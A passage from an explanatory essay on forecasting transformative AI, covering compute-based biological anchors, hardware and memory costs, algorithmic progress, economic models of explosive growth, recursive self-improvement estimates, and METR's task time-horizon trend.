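In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, refined the brain comparison in a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Earlier authors had mostly asked how much it would take to run one.

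Each of her six "anchors" is a way to estimate the training requirement from biology. The lowest uses what a brain computes while a person grows up. Multiplying 10^15 operations per second, a figure from a companion report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, by about 10^9 seconds (32 years) gives 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution.

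Three anchors in between assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use results from machine learning to estimate how many examples it needs. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. Longer tasks require more computation per example, so these anchors range from roughly 10^30 to 10^36 operations. The last anchor bases the number of adjustable values in the model on the size of the human genome.

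Cotra assigned a probability to each anchor and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. This produced a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050, whereas Kurzweil gave a single date.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computing used by a brain, or by evolution, is a poor guide to how much AI needs, because that depends on the algorithm, and engineers may find one that works quite differently. Cotra's wide range and her assumption that algorithms improve partly answer this objection. But if Yudkowsky is right, the anchors don't narrow the requirement even to a range of seventeen powers of ten.

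Developers have already exceeded the lowest anchor. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly forty times Cotra's estimate of the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The model was not transformative, which counts against the anchor unless much better algorithms were still to come.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that training on short tasks was more likely to work than she had thought. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson built a model in which AI gradually takes over research tasks and speeds up progress before it can do all of them.

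The growth rates in the original report also turned out to be too low. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing required about as often, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these rates amount to 1.3 doublings a year, which would close a ten-thousandfold gap in about ten years. At the rates researchers measured up to 2024, the same gap would close in about three and a half years.

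### What disks do for AI

Disks hold a model's training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. At four bytes each, they fill

15 × 10^12 × 4 = 60 × 10^12 bytes, or 60 terabytes

The disks would cost $840 at Backblaze's 2022 price of $14 per terabyte, and $552 billion at the IBM 350's price per megabyte.

Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Storing one copy of the training data would cost about $840, or roughly a thousandth of a percent as much, so a 99% drop in disk prices would save the developer about $832.

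A real training system needs much more storage than its dataset takes up. Meta's had 240 petabytes of solid-state drives, 4,000 times the size of the 60-terabyte dataset. The drives also had to save snapshots of the model quickly, so that the chips could resume after a failure without repeating much work. At the 2023 flash price of $50 per terabyte, the drives would have cost about $12 million. That is about 2.5% of the cost of the 16,000 chips used for the largest model, which would have been $480 million at $30,000 each.

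The long fall in disk prices made it possible to store the web's text and images, which developers now use to train models. But once storage is a few percent of the total cost, further price drops can't contribute much to AI capability.

### Fast memory as a bottleneck

A trained model's knowledge is in its weights, billions of numbers set during training. To produce each token of an answer, the chip has to read the weights from memory, and it can't start on the next token until it has finished the last. Ma and Patterson explain that memory, more than calculation, therefore limits how fast a model can produce tokens.

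A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on a chip with eight stacks of HBM3E, a generation of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack delivers at most about 1.25 terabytes per second, so all eight deliver about 10, and the chip needs 14 milliseconds to read the weights for one token. The calculations, about two per weight, would take a B200 only 0.06 milliseconds, so most of the chip's computing power goes unused.

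Flash storage is cheaper than fast memory but too slow to replace it. Ma and Patterson list a flash card that holds 4 terabytes but delivers only 4 gigabytes per second. Reading the same weights from it would take 35 seconds per token.

Operators can put more of the chip to use by answering many people at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for everything that each person's conversation contains. In a typical design with 80 layers, eight sets of stored values per layer and 128 numbers in each, one token takes

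2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes

The first 2 counts the two kinds of value the model stores, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 33 gigabytes. With eight HBM3E stacks of the largest size, the chip has about 400 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and eight such conversations. Reading all 400 gigabytes takes about 40 milliseconds, so each person gets at most 25 tokens a second, and the chip still spends most of its time waiting for memory.

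The gap between calculation speed and memory bandwidth has widened. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Newer kinds of model increase the demand on memory. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces calculation, but the system has to keep all of them in memory. Models that reason at length before answering produce more tokens, and each token requires another pass through memory.

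Ma and Patterson report that Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by building very fast memory into the processor itself, but language models outgrew it and both companies had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson consider stacked flash more promising for weights that rarely change. It would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar bandwidth, but each read would take much longer to start, and the cells would wear out if rewritten often.

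Calculations per dollar are therefore a poor guide to the cost of running a language model. They are more useful for estimating the cost of training one or processing a long prompt, because the chip can then process many tokens at once. The cost of generating answers depends more on the price of memory bandwidth, which for HBM was rising even before the shortage of 2025–2026.

### Splitting the growth in training computing

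The amount of computing in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. Growth in these two factors also multiplies, so the easiest way to compare their contributions is to count how many times each has doubled.

If training computing grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.32 times a year (log2(5)). If chip price-performance doubles every two years, it accounts for 0.5 of those doublings, or 22%. Growth in spending accounts for the other 1.82, so spending grows about 3.5-fold a year. The table shows how the result changes with other estimates.

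| Yearly growth in training computing | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Share from cheaper chips | Implied yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.41 times | 22% | 3.5 times |
| 5 times | 1.30 times | 16% | 3.8 times |
| 4 times | 1.41 times | 25% | 2.8 times |

The second row uses Epoch AI's late-2024 estimate that chips improve by 30% a year, taken here to mean 30% more computing per dollar. The third row uses a longer record of the largest training runs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the computing used in these runs as doubling every six months from 2010.

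Hardware's share of the growth in training computing looks larger when it is calculated as what remains after spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training computing for frontier models grew four to five times a year, and that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4 times a year. If computing grew 4.5-fold a year, spending accounts for 58% of the growth and everything else for 42%, though the two estimates cover somewhat different models and years. The remaining 42% also includes better use of each chip and shorter number formats, which Pilz and his co-authors say improved price-performance by up to a factor of ten. The usual figure of a fifth counts only improvements within one number format.

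Cheaper hardware can make a large difference even if it accounts for a small share of the growth. If chips had not become cheaper between 2012 and 2024, a $100 million training run in 2024 would have cost about $6.4 billion. Few companies would have paid that to find out whether a larger model worked better. Some of the growth in spending therefore depends on cheaper hardware, and that effect can't be separated out in the split.

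Spending can't keep growing this fast. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a $100 million training run becomes a run of more than $50 billion in five years. If budgets then stopped growing, all further growth in the largest run's computing would come from cheaper chips, and it would slow from fivefold a year to about 41% a year.

### Better algorithms and the price of a fixed capability

Developers also learn to train a model to the same standard with less computing. Pilz and his co-authors describe the combined effect with a formula:

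performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less and a fixed budget buys better performance.

ImageNet is a standard test in which a program has to recognise what is in a photograph. Training a program to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. If the price-performance of chips doubles every two years, hardware would explain a factor of 4 over those four years. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms halve the computing required for image recognition every nine months, which would explain a factor of 40. Together, hardware and algorithms would explain a 160-fold drop, close to the actual one, with algorithms accounting for most of it.

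For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months adds 1.5 doublings a year to the 2.32 from training computing. On these figures, spending accounts for 48% of the total growth, algorithms for 39% and cheaper chips for 13%.

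The price of using a model has fallen even faster. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute the fall to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To estimate how much came from algorithms, they compared only models that anyone can download and run, which reduces the effect of profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They estimate that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

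If hardware contributed another factor of 1.4, the two together would explain a fall of about 4.2-fold a year. Lower margins and other market changes would account for the rest of the five- to tenfold fall.

These figures describe a capability that already exists. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run. A company that always uses the best new models can therefore spend more each year, even as the price of matching the previous year's best performance falls.

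The percentages also make the effects of algorithms and hardware look easier to separate than they are. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that most had small effects. Much of the measured gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing. For small models, algorithms had improved much less than previously estimated. Some of the gain credited to better algorithms therefore depended on the hardware and spending that let developers use them at large scale.

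### How much capability does more computing buy?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with results in five fields. In each, steady gains required exponential increases in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in results explained by computing | Yearly growth in computing | Observations of results |
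|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 51% | 22 |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 70% | 33 |

If each player in a chess game had ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. Each extra move would take ten times as much computing. In weather forecasting, doubling the detail of a model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much.

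The percentages probably overstate computing's contribution. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a statistical fit to computing power also includes some of the effect of better software. Thompson and his co-authors cite a study in which a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing. They argue that the link is causal because engineers in these fields test the benefit of extra computing before paying for it. That is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show computing explains 88% of the progress in chess. The evidence for the protein result is even weaker, since only five of the models they found had usable data on computing.

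Language models show a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that using ten times as much computation to train a model lowered its prediction error by only about 11%.

Suppose capability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing. If budgets and algorithms stay the same, exponential improvement in hardware then produces only linear growth in capability. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year, and 8.3 years if it doubles every two and a half years. Even Kurzweil's double exponential would produce only exponential growth in capability.

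Chess programs improved steadily when measured in rating points, but exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. A player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80% against them, which is odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about 242 points, so it multiplies the odds by four. Neither measure shows how useful the improvement is, and we can't use hardware trends to decide between them.

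Steady gains can also have sudden consequences when they cross a threshold. Chess programs improved by about 38 rating points a year on average from 1957 to 2019, and during that period they went from losing to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to beating him. A forecaster needed to know Kasparov's rating as well as the price of computing to predict when that would happen.

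## Would ever-cheaper information technology make economic growth explode?

Information technology can keep getting cheaper for decades without making the economy grow much faster. For growth to explode, it would also have to replace most of the inputs that aren't getting cheaper, above all human labour. Past data show little such replacement. Those who expect an explosion argue that AI able to do any job would be a different kind of input from past computers.

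Kurzweil was vague about how cheaper information technology would affect economic growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* notes that *The Singularity Is Near* contains no numerical forecast of economic growth. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil did connect technology to growth, claiming that the American economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5% a year, which he thought was the limit policymakers were imposing.

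### A growth model that can explode

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what the missing step would require. He circulated a first version in 2015, and an economics journal published the paper in 2021. In his model, output Y comes from information capital K and labour L, with labour standing for every other input as well. Technology A improves and makes each unit of capital more productive. A standard way to write such a model is

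Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily capital and labour can replace each other. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more of it relative to labour. Capital's share of spending therefore grows when σ is above 1, because the quantity rises by more than the price falls, and shrinks when σ is below 1.

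Capital's share of income, α, determines how much a better computer adds to growth:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

The share itself changes with the amount of effective capital per worker:

α / (1 − α) = constant × (AK/L)^ρ

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 1.25. Each doubling of effective capital per worker then multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's by 2^((σ − 1)/σ), or about 1.15. If capital starts with a third of all income, fifteen doublings raise its share to 80%. With σ = 0.8, fifteen doublings reduce its share to less than 4%.

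If effective capital grows 15% a year, 10% from better technology and 5% from investment, it doubles fifteen times in about 70 years. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth goes off the chart after about the same time. Economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. The capital stock must then be growing 15% a year, since 0.8 × (10% + 15%) = 20%. Once capital earns almost all income, output is roughly proportional to the level of technology times the capital stock. Each machine then produces 10% more every year, and the economy reinvests part of that in more machines, so the growth rate keeps rising.

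Economic growth explodes in this simulation even though technology never improves faster than 10% a year, so an explosion doesn't require the superexponential hardware trend that Kurzweil claimed. But if σ is 1 and capital's share stays at a third, the same 10% improvement gives steady growth of 5% a year. If σ is below 1, growth per worker eventually falls to zero, because only capital improves in the model.

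In the explosive case, wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income approaches zero. The outcome for most people would depend on who owned the capital.

Nordhaus also concluded that consumers couldn't cause an explosion by shifting their spending towards products that are getting cheaper, because total consumption can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part. In fact, across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose share, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year.

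### Six tests of whether it has begun

If the economy were approaching such an explosion, several statistics should already be moving in predictable directions. Nordhaus checked six such predictions against American data up to 2014 or 2015. He defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and extrapolated the trends that pointed towards it.

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result | Time until singularity |
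|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | His estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None given |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None given |
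| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative | None given |

The first test matters most, but its result depends heavily on assumptions. Nordhaus gets an elasticity above 1 if he assumes that technology has favoured capital and labour equally, and below 1 if he allows a steady bias towards one of them. Estimates from earlier studies he cites range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for the world economy.

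The last test addresses an objection by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agrees that they miss some of it. For example, a phone camera that cost about $20 to make had replaced a separate camera costing $100 to $200. But when a business buys a computer that is better than the statistics show, the unmeasured improvement should raise that business's measured productivity. An airline that filled more seats by using software missing from the statistics would look more productive. Nordhaus found no such increase across industries outside information technology.

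One version of his paper, summarised in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, replaces the elasticity and mismeasurement tests with two others, both of which fail: that capital goods should become very cheap and that wages should grow faster and faster.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias about the 2015 version, the economist Robin Hanson stressed that four of the six predictions failed against the data and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. He added that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

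The projected dates are less certain than the directions of the trends. Nordhaus extends a trend of 0.47 percentage points a year and expects capital's share to reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti put capital's share at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. That is a slightly slower rise of 0.39 points a year, and at that rate the share would reach 80% in about 2120. Their definition differs from his, and economists still disagree about why the share has risen. Some of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors.

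Newer data could change the result for information capital soonest, because technology companies are spending so much on AI data centres. But a rise in information capital's share wouldn't necessarily support the model. Nordhaus values capital at current prices, and the memory shortage of 2025–2026 made servers more expensive. If a company pays twice as much for the same equipment, the share rises without any extra computing. The comparison of capital with output avoids this problem because it adjusts for price and quality.

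Rising productivity growth would be more persuasive evidence, but the rise would have to be large and last for years. US productivity grew quickly between about 1995 and 2004, when businesses adopted computers and the internet, but growth then slowed instead of exploding.

### When a sector becomes too cheap to matter

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why rapid progress in one part of the economy can add less and less to overall growth. Production consists of many tasks, and if they can't easily replace one another, the ones that are hard to improve limit how fast the economy grows. The argument extends William Baumol's 1960s work on "cost disease". Baumol noticed that string quartets need as many musicians as ever while factories need fewer workers, so live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured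 goods and takes a larger share of spending.

Storage is an extreme example of a product that has become cheaper, with the price per megabyte falling about 440-million-fold between 1956 and 2026. If each 1% fall in price had led people to store only 0.5% more, spending on storage would have dropped by a factor of about 21,000. If it had led them to store 1.25% more, spending would have risen 145-fold. Growing incomes and new uses also affect spending, but the price chart alone is compatible with either outcome.

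A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its rate of improvement. If storage makes up 0.5% of spending and improves 13% a year, the rate at which disk prices have fallen since 2012, it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth. Doubling the rate of improvement would add the same amount again, but that extra growth would disappear if storage's share of spending then fell by half.

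Computers seem to have moved from above the dividing line, an elasticity of 1, to below it. Nordhaus calculated how businesses' holdings of different kinds of capital responded to falling prices. For information-processing equipment, the elasticity was 1.70 in 1965–1989, 1.03 in 1989–2000 and 0.71 in 2000–2015. For computers alone it was 0.60 in the last period, so they became a smaller part of the capital stock as they became cheaper. Software had an elasticity of 1.25. The cost curves for storage and computing therefore describe hardware, whose share of the capital stock was shrinking while software's grew.

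Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. They divide the economy into tasks with a low elasticity of substitution, 0.3 in their main case, and calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that originally went to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1% when σ is 0.3, and by 2% when σ is 0.5. Roughly a third of the economy pays for work that people could do at a computer. An infinite amount of that work would raise output by about 19% when σ is 0.3, and by about 50% when σ is 0.5.

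These figures probably understate the effect, because they assume that nothing else changes and that people whose work the machines take over don't move to other tasks. If all the freed labour and capital moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise output by about 78% with σ at 0.3. That enormous increase would happen only once, and afterwards the remaining tasks would again limit growth.

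The elasticity here is between tasks, whereas Nordhaus's is between capital and labour as a whole. The two can differ because machines can take over tasks from workers. Bookkeeping is a poor substitute for cleaning an office, but a program can replace a bookkeeper completely. Capital as a whole can therefore replace labour fairly easily over several decades, even if σ between tasks is well below 1.

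Jones and Tonetti estimate that this process accounts for most past growth in American productivity. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines improved much faster than people, and the economy benefited mainly by giving machines more tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT, an unusual source, for how many tasks businesses had automated in each period. If there was half as much automation, machines could have improved as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3.6 in the main estimate.

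### The researchers behind Moore's law

The history of chip research is a test of Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By the 2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

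Their result fits a simple equation, similar to the modified version of Kurzweil's model in which knowledge gets harder to find:

growth rate of density = constant × researchers × density^(−β)

Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, which raises density about 3.4-million-fold over 43 years. If research effort had to increase 18-fold to keep the rate constant, β is about 0.19. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would have fallen to about 9% a year by the end, and density would have risen only about 1,200-fold.

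These estimates already include the help that engineers got from better computers. Chip designers in the 2010s used far more powerful software than their predecessors, but the industry still needed many more designers. The feedback that Kurzweil describes existed, but it was too weak on its own even to keep progress steady.

The same equation shows why AI might change this. Progress accelerates if each 1% rise in density increases research effort by more than 0.19%. If computers could replace researchers entirely, and chip research needed nothing else, effort would rise about 1% for each 1% rise in computing power, several times the 0.19% needed. But chip research also needs factories, equipment and experiments, which may not grow as fast as computing power.

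Chips are also an unusually favourable case. For ideas across the economy, Jones and Tonetti use a value equivalent to β = 3, based on the same research by Bloom and his colleagues. At that value, research effort has to grow 3% for every 1% improvement to keep progress steady.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Growth had sped up so much that the best fit was close to a hyperbola, and in his central projection output reached infinity in about 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the historical pattern was unstable, and his richer models allowed for collapse as well as explosion.

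Growth in recent decades has been slower than Roodman's model would predict. In the discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant argued that periods of slow or fast acceleration tend to persist, so the current slow period should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant didn't consider Nordhaus's method inherently more reliable, because it uses a short run of data and makes strong assumptions about how technology will change. Estimates of economic output before modern times are also largely guesswork.

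In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, describes how AI could cause explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better ideas raised food production, and more food supported more people. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do human work would restore it, because an economy could use its extra output to build more AI workers. Davidson argues that standard growth theory gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century.

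*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, develops the same idea. Today, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets less than twice the output. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can double both. Better technology then adds to output that is already growing as fast as the machines. In the simplest case, with no human labour at all,

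growth of capital = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. Diminishing returns to research would delay these doublings, but any continued progress would still make growth accelerate.

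In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one on an aircraft doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Past automation mostly resembled the first change, so past estimates of the elasticity are a poor guide to the second. This is the best reason to doubt that his tests would give decades of warning.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They found most unlikely to settle the question but thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. An AI workforce could expand faster than a human one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. But much of that expansion came from rising investment, which can't continue for long unless AI raises output.

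In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Even if infinitely productive machines did 95% of tasks, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, because the remaining 5% would limit it.

These tasks might include caring for a confused elderly patient at night or rewiring an old building. Better robots could take over some of them, but people may prefer a human for others even when a machine could do them. Hanson had already argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that a technology must meet strong conditions to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He could not easily see how any single new technology would meet them, though he thought all the new technologies of the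 next 150 years might do so together.

In the simulation that continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. The paths with and without complete automation look almost the same for the next 75 years. A test like Nordhaus's could therefore give the same result whether or not an explosion was coming.

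In their faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes infinite in about 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even this is too slow, because AI will take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Bayesian Investor puts the simulated growth rate for 2040 at 13% and expects at least 30% by then. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which real growth would first have to reach. The United States has grown at about half that rate for 150 years, according to Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026).

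Jones thinks that AI may well make growth accelerate, but that weak links will probably slow the process. He observes that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents his essay as a case for modest effects in the medium term, even if AI capabilities keep growing very rapidly.

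*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to these bottlenecks. The historical evidence supports the economists' view for AI that does some tasks much better than people and others badly. If AI and robots could do every task more cheaply than people, the economists' own models would also predict explosive growth, unless energy, materials or regulation prevented it.

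### AI that improves AI

AI research could speed up before AI takes over the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow faster and faster without more human researchers or more computing power. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

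The loop has three links. More capable AI increases research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so their estimate is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

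They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A tenfold increase in training computing has come with a gain of about 15 points, and they assume that making algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same amount. In the units of the formula, the third factor is about 6.5. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, each point gained leads to improvements worth one more point.

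They then compare this with what developers reported. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive, and the paper assumes that the older one had no clear effect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

At 9%, each point leads to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The feedback more than doubles the effect of an outside improvement, but then dies out. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

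The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when gains from every stage of development are counted. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research is 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort, since experiments need computing too.

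A second method in their paper gives a lower estimate. The gain in effort per point should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. If that share were 10%, each point would raise effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For each point to raise effort by 15%, the share would have to be at least half. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

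In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists who wrote the paper call its estimates a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI's effect on research is probably increasing, so the 9% figure averages weaker earlier effects with stronger later ones. Data, experiments or computing power for training could still become bottlenecks. So could local opposition, which helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

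Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the whole economy is. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Those skills may be enough to improve algorithms. But by Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, such skills have a limited effect on total output as long as the rest of the economy still needs people.

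AI has had little effect on businesses so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Jones and Tonetti report academic forecasts for the next decade that range from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Even the highest forecast would leave American growth closer to 3% than to the 6% that Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation reaches by 2030, a difference large enough to see in a few years of ordinary statistics.

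## Why do AGI forecasters disagree about what to extrapolate?

Most AGI forecasts now start from what AI systems can already do. Kurzweil took his dates from the price of computing, and chip prices were still a main input to Cotra's biological anchors report in 2020. Forecasters in 2026 are more likely to extend a trend in test scores, estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, or ask experts for their judgement. They disagree about which of these to trust, how far back a trend should start, and whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work.

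### METR's time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, and if β is 1, it is a quarter of h, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80%.

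The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

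The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The growth rate depends heavily on which models the calculation includes, as the doubling times from METR (2026) show. The last column projects growth at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to one of 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Starting year | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Horizon reaches one month |
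|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

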